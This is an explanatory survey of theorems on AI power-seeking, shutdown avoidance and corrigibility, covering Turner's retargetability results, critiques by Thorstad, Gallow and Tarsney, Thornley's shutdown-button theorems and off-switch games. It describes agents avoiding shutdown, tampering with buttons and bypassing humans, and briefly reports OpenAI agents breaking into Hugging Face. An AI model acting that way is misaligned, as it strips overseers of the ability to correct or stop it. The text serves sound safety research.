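A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is n-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ meet three conditions for every setting θ that favours A:

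1. p(A | φᵢθ) < p(B | φᵢθ) for each i, so every permutation reverses the preference.
2. Each φᵢθ is itself an allowed setting.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

The theorem is that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof extends the pairing argument by using n permutations, each of which maps every setting that favours A to one that favours B. By the third condition, the n resulting copies do not overlap, so the group that favours B is at least n times as large as the group that favours A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, which gives the ratio of four to two. The theorem also settles the 2021 paper's question of whether more permutations guarantee a stronger tendency.

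Many procedures qualify, including some that no one would call ambitious. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the six arrangements divide as follows:

| Procedure | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
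| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Random choice qualifies because two of the three outcomes involve survival, so survival has probability 2/3 under every setting. The definition constrains only settings that favour death, and random choice has none, so it meets the definition vacuously. A procedure that always chooses death fails because every setting favours death and no permutation changes that.

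The theorem is so broad that "seeking power" includes an agent that chooses at random and happens to land in the larger set of outcomes. The result follows from one set being larger than the other and the decision procedure not systematically favouring the smaller one.

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Down takes the player down a ladder. A procedure that assigns a reward to each first action and picks the one with the highest reward is fourfold retargetable away from "down", so at least four times as many reward settings lead it to avoid the ladder as to take it.

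A simple learning procedure gives the same ratio. It runs 100 trials, occasionally choosing an action at random, and then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward.

Now suppose the player dies unless he climbs down at once. If the settings attach rewards to where the player ends up, the tendency is to climb down, because that keeps more outcomes available. If they attach rewards to the first action, the tendency is still to do something else. The same theorem therefore gives opposite predictions depending on which outcomes someone permutes.

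The main application concerns whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. A reward function assigns a number to every screen that could be visible at step 1,000, and the procedure brings about the screen with the highest number. Far more of these screens require leaving the room than don't, because the player could be in many other rooms with many combinations of items and points. If the ratio, rounded down, is n, the player leaves under at least n times as many permutations of the reward function (ways of reassigning its numbers among the screens) as he stays. The player could also leave and return to a screen that was available without leaving, but this only adds to the cases in which he leaves.

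Few designers would assign a separate number to every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that assign one value to each of the four kinds of item. The player can get only a key in the first room, but can find the other three kinds beyond it. They prove that a procedure that maximizes such a reward leaves the first room for at least three times as many permutations of the values as it stays.

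Real learning algorithms do not always behave this way. DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room under any of these four-item rewards. Permuting the values does not change this, so the theorem does not apply to DQN. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable because they explore more.

### Conditions that readers missed

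In an online discussion, one critic complained that readers could hardly tell what the 2021 theorems prove. The main text contains 22 numbered definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones, while the abstract refers only to "certain environmental symmetries". The critic also listed kinds of environment that they said the theorems do not cover. Much of that list, but not all of it, is accurate for the published version.

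**Chance.** The published definitions allow actions to have random effects, although the critic said that the theorems generally do not apply in such cases. A copy has to match the probabilities exactly. Suppose that turning left lands the robot in the cupboard 90 per cent of the time and in a ditch 10 per cent, while turning right lands it in the kitchen 80 per cent of the time and in the ditch 20 per cent. Swapping names cannot turn 90 and 10 into 80 and 20, so the result about actions does not apply, even if a hundred rooms lie beyond the kitchen. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes the symmetry requirement hard to meet.

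The theorems can apply to environments with cycles, such as the paper's main example, in which the agent can alternate between two states. But a copy must also match the cycles. An agent that alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each, and relabeling the rooms cannot turn that into staying in one room. So if left leads to a two-room loop and right leads to a thousand dead ends, the theorem about end points does not show that right is better for most reward functions.

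**Reversible actions.** The critic was largely right about the result on actions. The result's conclusion about POWER requires that the agent cannot return after taking the less powerful action. Its conclusion about optimality fails if the agent can return and take a third action that leads somewhere new. Most steps across a room are reversible, but they have little effect on POWER. If two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The result is more relevant to decisions the agent cannot undo, such as whether to break a vase.

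The theorem about end points allows reversible moves, but it does not cover the actions the agent takes on the way. A robot that tends not to settle in the middle of a room may still walk through the middle. The theorem also requires a discount factor of exactly 1. Because POWER varies continuously with the discount factor, a strict difference in POWER at 1 remains when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether the tendency to be optimal also remains.

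The tendency to survive depends on how the states are described. Suppose each state in Pac-Man includes a complete log of the player's key presses, and the log keeps growing after he dies. Death then leads to as many different logs as survival does, and a reward function can give each log its own reward. By symmetry, as many permutations favour death as favour survival, so the tendency to survive disappears. One can reasonably reply that such a log is artificial, since a dead player would normally have no further effect on the game, and that few people would want to reward arbitrary strings of key presses. But both replies rely on judgements about which models and goals are realistic, and the theorem does not provide those judgements.

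The same is true of the step from "most" to "likely". The count gives every permutation equal weight, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but say it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### The theorem that was partly tautological

The first version of this work, from 2019, contained a theorem that seemed to connect power directly with optimal behaviour. It divided a state's POWER into contributions from the different courses the agent could follow. According to the theorem, if one set of courses contributed 2K times as much POWER as another, the first set was at least K times as likely to contain the optimal course.

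Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem with how Turner had interpreted the theorem. Each course's contribution was already weighted by its probability of being optimal, so calculating the contributions required knowing the probabilities that the theorem seemed to predict. In December 2019 Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, calling the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no error in the proofs, so a proof checker would not have caught the problem.

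He illustrated the difficulty with a choice of school, an example Shah had suggested. College leads to two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its students can still go to college afterwards, so trade school leaves more careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, a college career is best two times out of three, and in those cases going straight to college is better. Turner and colleagues later calculated that in an environment like this, the more powerful option had a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other option, yet was optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

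Turner softened the title of his original post, which the correction calls "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs", to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought there was a good chance of a fully general theorem that an agent in any given state tends to seek states that give it more control over the future. The appendix to the 2021 paper contains a counterexample in which an action leads to more POWER for most reward functions but isn't optimal for most of them. The published theorem about actions doesn't cover such cases because it requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other. The options after trade school contain no copy of the options after college, since the two college careers start one step later.

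## Whether the power-seeking theorems describe trained agents

The power-seeking theorems compare numbers of reward functions, but a developer who trains a network gets one network and wants to know what it will do. A prediction about that network needs three further assumptions:

- The network has a goal, meaning that its choices fit some reward function even in situations that training did not cover.
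- Training picks that goal roughly as the count supposes, without strongly favouring some permutations of a reward function over others.
- The network pursues the goal competently enough to notice when an action closes off useful options.

The theorem is true however training picks goals, but the probability that a trained network avoids shutdown can vary greatly with how training picks them. Suppose that 99 permutations of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown and one favours accepting it. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability that the network avoids shutdown is 99 per cent. If training is 99 times as likely to produce the accepting goal as any single one of the others, the probability falls to 50 per cent. If it is 10,000 times as likely, the probability is about 1 per cent.

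### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply the missing step. They assume that the agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. They also assume that training picks this function at random from the training-compatible goal set, with every member equally likely. This set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

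The set of goals that fit an agent's training can have more than one member. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a state it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown with certainty. The other actions lead to states that are also new to the agent, and some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. No reward is negative. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive a recurrent state's reward on every visit.

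With discount factor γ, a visit at step t has weight γ^(t − 1), and the discounted visit count is the sum of these weights. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can be in a workshop at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, the count is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26. If it can be there only at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, the count is about 0.59, but it rises to 9.55 when γ is 0.99. The proof uses only recurrent states whose count is above 1. Any recurrent state that the agent can reach with certainty meets this condition when γ is close enough to 1.

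Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 10 and the workshop gives 1 per visit. The total reward is 10 for shutting down and 5.26 for the workshop, so the agent shuts down unless another option has a higher total. If the two rewards are swapped, the workshop's total is 52.6 and shutdown's is 1, so the agent avoids shutdown. The same thing happens whenever shutdown was optimal before the swap. Shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than the workshop's, because the agent can collect the workshop's reward repeatedly. The swap moves that higher reward to the workshop, which then has a higher total than shutdown.

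Each qualifying recurrent state allows a different swap. If there are n such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least n compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours accepting it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 99 per cent when n is 99.

The argument also requires the swapped goal to remain compatible with training. This holds if the agent could not have reached the swapped states from its training states, but the paper does not list that condition, and a proof checker would have rejected the step without it. The paper relies only on the agent never having visited the swapped states, which is not enough. Suppose one training level had a door that the agent never opened. If a swap puts a large reward behind that door, walking past it is no longer optimal, so the new goal does not fit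 the agent's behaviour.

Krakovna and Kramar name six simplifying assumptions: a learned goal, a random choice from the compatible set, finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and no way back from the new state to any state seen in training. If rewards can be negative, the agent may choose shutdown both before and after the swap. For example, if shutdown gives a reward of -1 and each workshop visit gives -3, the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown gives -3 and the workshop gives -5.26 in total, so the agent still shuts down. An agent that learned to dislike every additional step, as AlphaProof's reward encourages, could have such a goal.

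Giving the shutdown reward only once also helps the proof. Turner and colleagues instead treat shutdown as a state where the agent stays and collects the same reward at every step. Then, with γ = 0.9, a shutdown state that gives a reward of 10 per step is worth 100, and a workshop that gives 9 every second step is worth about 47. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 90 and the workshop about 53, so shutdown is still worth more.

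### A mouse, a cheese and a corner

Turner argued in an online discussion that a real network, which steered a mouse through mazes, had already contradicted the assumption that goals are chosen at random. In training, the mouse earned a reward only by reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner.

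Training was compatible with countless other goals for the new mazes, such as reaching the bottom-left square. Goals that involve neither the cheese nor the corner vastly outnumber those that do, so if training had chosen a goal at random, the mouse would almost certainly have done something else. Turner had predicted the actual behaviour by assuming that a network learns to pursue things that regularly accompanied reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another agent that fits this pattern. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

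The reply on behalf of Krakovna and Kramar was that the compatible set predicts only what most of its goals have in common, a tendency to avoid shutdown, and was never meant to predict where a mouse would go. Turner accepted the distinction, but the prediction still rests on a random choice that the maze network did not make. The reply also suggested that an agent with the motives Turner described would show some power-seeking, because power-seeking so often coincided with reward in training. That may be right, but the argument relies on the agent's training history and does not require counting goals.

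Participants in the same discussion also considered what it means for a network to have a goal. One noted that the theorem requires only that the network's behaviour be optimal for some reward function, not that the network store one. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact. In the extreme case, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. If "has a goal" means only this, the assumption holds for every network and doesn't help predict what any of them will do.

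### Turner's change of view

Turner came to regard optimal policies as a misleading frame for alignment, as the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had urged in an earlier exchange with him. Ngo argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would take infinite computation. An optimal human, he said, would be born with a vast store of knowledge, and we learn nothing from that about how people behave. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can match a skilled player's answers in simple cases although no skill went into it. He also pointed out that one can make useful claims about AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays StarCraft, while knowing almost nothing about perfect play in the game.

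At the time, Turner defended his focus on optimal behaviour. It is easier to analyse than almost optimal behaviour, so he wanted to start there, as a physicist might start with a simplified model. If a design would be dangerous at the optimum, he argued, its developer needs a strong explanation of why training will stop at safer behaviour. A theorem about the optimum can also rule out some behaviour. Nobody knows how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Likewise, a superintelligent agent won't overlook that survival serves most goals if people can already see it.

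The chess argument supports the assumption of competence, most strongly where the wrong choice is much worse than the right one. The toy robot in the hall lost 8 points by turning left, so even a policy that was only close to optimal rarely turned left. When two options are nearly equal in value, a slightly suboptimal policy can choose the worse one. The argument doesn't support the other two assumptions, which Ngo addressed in his reply. He said that the goals a network might learn are very different from the reward functions a designer might write, and that training might be bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes at all.

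Turner later wrote that Ngo had been very right and that ignoring him had made the work far less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are relevant to agents that plan using their own utility function. He prefers the 2022 paper to the 2021 one because the later paper does not require optimal policies.

Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, arguing that reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters, and that nothing guarantees the network will seek reward. He wrote that confusion on this point had led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he called himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and gave his two papers as the examples.

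He mainly criticized the argument that, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty, training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme. He quoted Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Suppose a network has learned the correct answers to some yes-or-no questions and faces 20 new ones. More than a million sets of new answers fit the training data, but only one is entirely right. A set chosen at random would get half of the new answers right on average. Yet trained networks often do well on new questions. In Belrose and Pope's example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers it had not seen.

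This is good evidence that training does not pick at random from everything that fits the data. It doesn't show whether training favours goals that support shutdown or goals that oppose it. The bias that helps with addition is probably towards simple rules, and Turner had earlier suggested that most simple goals might be power-seeking. He also limited his 2024 argument to language models with light further training. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Developers have since moved towards that kind of training for their agents.

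### Shutdown as a large region

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the theorems as mathematics but asks whether they support the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he has other values too. An agent might likewise prefer to stay switched on without wanting to take over the world. To connect the first preference to the second, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They label this claim a conjecture, so Thorstad's objection applies mostly to readers who cite the theorems as proof of it.

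In one of his examples, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that the agent will usually do best by entering it, rather than avoiding it as it would shutdown. Suppose that a patient agent could settle in any of 1,000 states in Dreamland or 10 outside, with independent random rewards drawn from the same distribution. The best state would be in Dreamland 99 per cent of the time.

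Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same and value them alike, then neither the number of states nor the fact that ordinary shutdown is a single state predicts behaviour.

The best reply is to grant that counting states is a mistake. Most goals that worry people concern features of the outside world, such as how many paperclips exist. Counting a different sheep doesn't change the number of paperclips, so for such a goal all of Dreamland is one outcome, while the outside world contains many. The theorem can apply to these outcomes instead of to states. Turner and Tadepalli did something similar in Montezuma's Revenge when they permuted the values of four kinds of item instead of the values of every screen. This reply preserves the tendency to avoid shutdown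 for goals about the outside world, but the theorem does not show that trained networks have such goals.

The easy fix is also doubtful. In the model, nothing can remove an agent from Dreamland, but a real Dreamland would run on computers that people could switch off. An agent that valued its time there would have a reason to protect those computers, which is the behaviour the fix was supposed to prevent. Even so, Dreamland shows, as the log of key presses in Pac-Man does, that the theorems' conclusions depend on how the states are described.

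### What permuted goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state between 0 and 2, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with another state's value can make the agent prefer one of two rooms instead, and most permutations do make it avoid shutdown. But that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permuted goals.

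He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations of values that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit a crime. He expects that a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training would likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

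In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also emphasises a limitation that Turner and colleagues acknowledge, which is that counting reward functions ignores designers' attempts to choose a good one. If the model leaves out designers' judgement, the theorems show at most that designers should use judgement when choosing a reward function.

Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, provides material for a good reply by using random goals to represent an observer's ignorance. On this reading, permutations describe what someone should expect if they have no information about which outcomes the agent prefers, not what might have happened to the agent. Similarly, if a stranger is choosing from a menu, it is reasonable to treat the dishes alike until we learn something about the stranger.

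This answers the charge that permutations are irrelevant, but it assumes an ignorant observer, and someone who knows how a network was trained has no reason to treat all permutations alike. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real AI systems have anything close to random goals. The old lady example relies instead on our long experience that most people do not grow up to be robbers, and we have no comparable record for superintelligent agents. Thorstad infers that such agents would learn decent values, because language models already show moral understanding. But his 2024 paper distinguishes understanding from motivation, and an agent could understand morality without being motivated to act on it.

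### Random desires without a Markov decision process

Two philosophers have asked, in a more general setting, what follows if an agent's goals are chosen at random. Both assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, but they don't use rewards that add up over time.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia who assigns a random value to every way the world might turn out. The values are independent, and their probability distributions are symmetric around the same average. If Sia makes only one choice, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are.

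With three or more acts, an act with one certain outcome is more often the best, and also more often the worst, than an act that could lead to many outcomes. This is because the expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it usually lies near the middle. If the random numbers follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for an even chance of two, and 0.5 for an even chance of four. In an illustration with different spreads, Sia picks the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

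Gallow finds two other tendencies when Sia makes several choices in a row. In many situations she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, since her future self will then choose what she now wants. She also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she sees five prizes one at a time and can take one or wait for the next. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she takes the first only when it is the best of the five, so she passes it up four times in five.

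This resembles the result about keeping options open, but it is not a drive to survive. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. Even if an agent is more likely to choose one act than another, both may be improbable.

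Tarsney assumes less about how the goals vary. He requires that permuted goals be equally likely, that no range of goals be impossible, and that the agent prefer some outcomes to others. He then ranks situations by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can obtain in them.

| Situation A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A |
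| A also allows a small change in any direction from each of B's lotteries | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes trade places | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A also allows a small change in any direction after that trade | is more likely to choose A |

Real options usually involve trade-offs that none of these rankings can settle. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations could predict a random agent's choices in this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

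| Agent's goal | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent with only one bad outcome wants to avoid it, while an agent with only one good outcome wants to make it more likely. We can't tell which situation gives more power in the relevant sense without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

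The exception is an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is useful for nearly every goal, and an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts a good deal if future agents have a real chance of near-absolute power, but may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

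The two papers differ most over whether two acts can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney compares situations that share outcomes, so one situation can offer every outcome the other does and more. Gallow argues that, in the choices that matter, a full description of an outcome includes the act that led to it. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might simply prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world. Tarsney allows for such preferences, but thinks an observer who knows nothing about the agent should expect it to be attracted to power as readily as averse to it. This disagreement, too, is about what goals a real agent would have.

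### What behaviour could confirm

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This counts against the idea that a badly worded instruction must produce a monstrous plan. But this was a conversation with one model, the question made the right answer obvious, and the model's reply had no consequences for it.

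Tests in which a model can act are more informative, but a model seizing resources or avoiding shutdown would not necessarily confirm the theorems. It might do so because the action serves a goal, as the theorems suppose. It might also be following an instruction too literally, copying behaviour from stories about AI in its training text, or repeating a habit that earned reward. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. That motive was specific to their setting, and counting possible goals would not have identified it.

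Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving one model a hundred tasks that differ only in their goal, including some that it can complete only by letting itself be shut down. A model that plans towards its goals should accept shutdown in those tasks and avoid it in many of the others, while a model with a habit of resisting would resist in both. A model that passed this test would meet the assumptions about having a goal and pursuing it competently, at least for goals that people assign. The share of tasks in which it avoided shutdown would still depend on which tasks the researchers wrote, and would not show what goals training produces when nobody assigns one.

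## Theorems about agents and shutdown buttons

The power-seeking theorems predict little about a trained agent unless we know which goals training favours. Other theorems concern whether a single agent with certain preferences will leave its off switch alone.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described an agent they called corrigible. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley (2024) sets a narrower goal in *The shutdown problem*, defining the problem as how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that does nothing could easily leave its button alone, but it is difficult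 to get the same behaviour from a useful one.

### From a preference to an action

Suppose an agent can do one of three things about its button. The percentages are its own estimates for the next step.

| Option | Someone presses the button | Nobody presses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 50% |
| Try to prevent a press | 10% | 90% |
| Try to cause a press | 90% | 10% |

Thornley assumes that the choice changes only these probabilities and has no effect on what follows a press or its absence. He also places six conditions on the agent:

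| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | How the agent ranks two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. |
| Backward Induction | The agent looks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not mind tampering in itself. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button. |
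| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If two outcomes are equally good to the agent, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it. |
| Transitivity | If the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B. |

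Theorem 1 is that an agent of this kind will choose to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and will choose to cause one if it prefers to shut down. The proof for an agent that prefers to keep running goes as follows:

1. Running on after tampering differs from running on after leaving the button alone only in what the agent did to the button. The agent doesn't mind tampering, so the two are equally good. The same is true of shutting down.
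2. Looking one step ahead, the agent therefore treats "prevent" as a 90 per cent chance of running on, "leave" as a 50 per cent chance and "cause" as a 10 per cent chance.
3. It prefers running on, so by Better Chances it prefers 90 per cent to 50 or 10.
4. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an option if it strictly prefers another one, so it prevents the press.

If the agent prefers to shut down, the same steps lead it to cause a press. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because the agent loses nothing by tampering in this setting. For example, if the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 9.99, it gets 9.999 on average by preventing a press and 9.995 by leaving the button alone.

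An agent that tries to cause its own shutdown is easy to construct. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which every reward is negative except the reward at shutdown, which is zero. An optimal agent in that model shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

### Why useful agents care about the button

Theorem 1 does not apply to an agent that has no preference about whether its button is pressed. Theorem 2 shows that it is hard for such an agent to be useful. It assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity, as Theorem 1 does, and adds Completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

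Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Each run is either short or long, and the agent finds between 0 and 5 facts. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3. Then it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3, and the short run with 3 to a long run with 2. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs. Real agents will have less tidy preferences, but the more finely an agent distinguishes results, the fewer ties it can have.

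Developers could try to restore the ties by adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function, as Stuart Armstrong proposed, so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. This approach violates Option Set Independence, and Soares and colleagues found several ways in which the resulting agents still fail to be shutdownable.

### The price of patience

In practice tampering takes time and computing power that the agent could spend on its task. Theorem 3 concerns how much an agent would give up. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and that an empty step just before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then:

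- It prefers "0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, 0 facts, shutdown".
- It is indifferent between "50 facts, 0 facts, shutdown" and "50 facts, shutdown".
- It therefore prefers "0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, shutdown".

The agent would give up all 50 facts to stay on for another step. A more patient agent, which would trade 100 facts now for 101 later, would give up 100.

The general theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. If such an agent is willing to trade an earlier gain for a later one in the way Thornley specifies, it is also willing to make an earlier sacrifice either to prevent or to cause a later shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the larger the sacrifice it is willing to make. An agent with no patience would consider only its next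 action, and Thornley expects that it would seem to us to be flailing wildly.

The theorem shows how much an agent would sacrifice to tamper with the shutdown button, but not how much tampering would require it to sacrifice. Developers could train a fairly impatient agent and make tampering require more than it would give up. Thornley thinks this approach seems promising, but people would have to ensure that the required sacrifice always stays above what the agent would accept.

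### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports a more hopeful result for a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Only the human knows which.

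| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Ask a human who errs at rate e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e |

With a perfect human, asking is best because the human presses the button only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result requires the press to depend on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, less than acting at once.

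If the human errs with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so asking is better only while e is below 0.4. The robot would be wrong 40 per cent of the time if it always acted, so in this example it defers only while the human errs less often than it would by itself. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. If it is certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it bypass the human. This can be reasonable, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off. But it also means that a robot may defer less as it learns more, and that a confident but mistaken robot won't defer when it should.

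Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a standard game of incomplete information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version represents an irrational human as someone who minimizes their own utility. They instead assume a human whose reasoning is sound but limited, and prove that a robot must then represent its uncertainty about the human's utility to stay under supervision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains the same result. Standard neural networks that learn from human preferences do not meet this requirement because they output a single estimate. Benavoli and colleagues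 also point out that developers usually make people choose between two answers even when they cannot rank them. These people may choose differently on different days, and a system that learns from their choices then treats them as irrational.

Even a rational human may not be enough if each side knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown although it shares the human's payoffs. Suppose a robot is considering whether to delete some files. Only the robot can see whether a backup exists, and only the human knows whether anyone needs the files. The four cases are equally likely, and the numbers give the value of deletion:

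| | Nobody needs the files | Someone needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | +10 | +5 |
| No backup | +10 | −20 |

If the robot always asks before deleting the files, the human refuses whenever someone needs them, because deleting needed files is worth −7.5 on average. The average result is 5. It rises to 6.25 if the robot asks only when there is no backup and otherwise deletes the files without permission. The robot could solve the problem here by mentioning the backup, but according to the paper, measures that seem helpful sometimes make the result worse.

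The off-switch game doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because in that game leaving the button alone changes what the robot can expect if nobody presses it. If the robot asks a perfect human and she lets it proceed, the action is certain to be worth 10, whereas if it bypasses her, the action is worth 2 on average. Thornley's setting excludes cases where leaving the button alone makes such a difference.

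### One reward or several

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that, for agents that maximize a single reward signal, no reward function satisfies all the requirements of corrigibility across a set of environments with three features. A shutdown action gives zero reward forever. A tampering action fixes all later rewards at a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Catastrophic states, which people want to avoid, have positive rewards.

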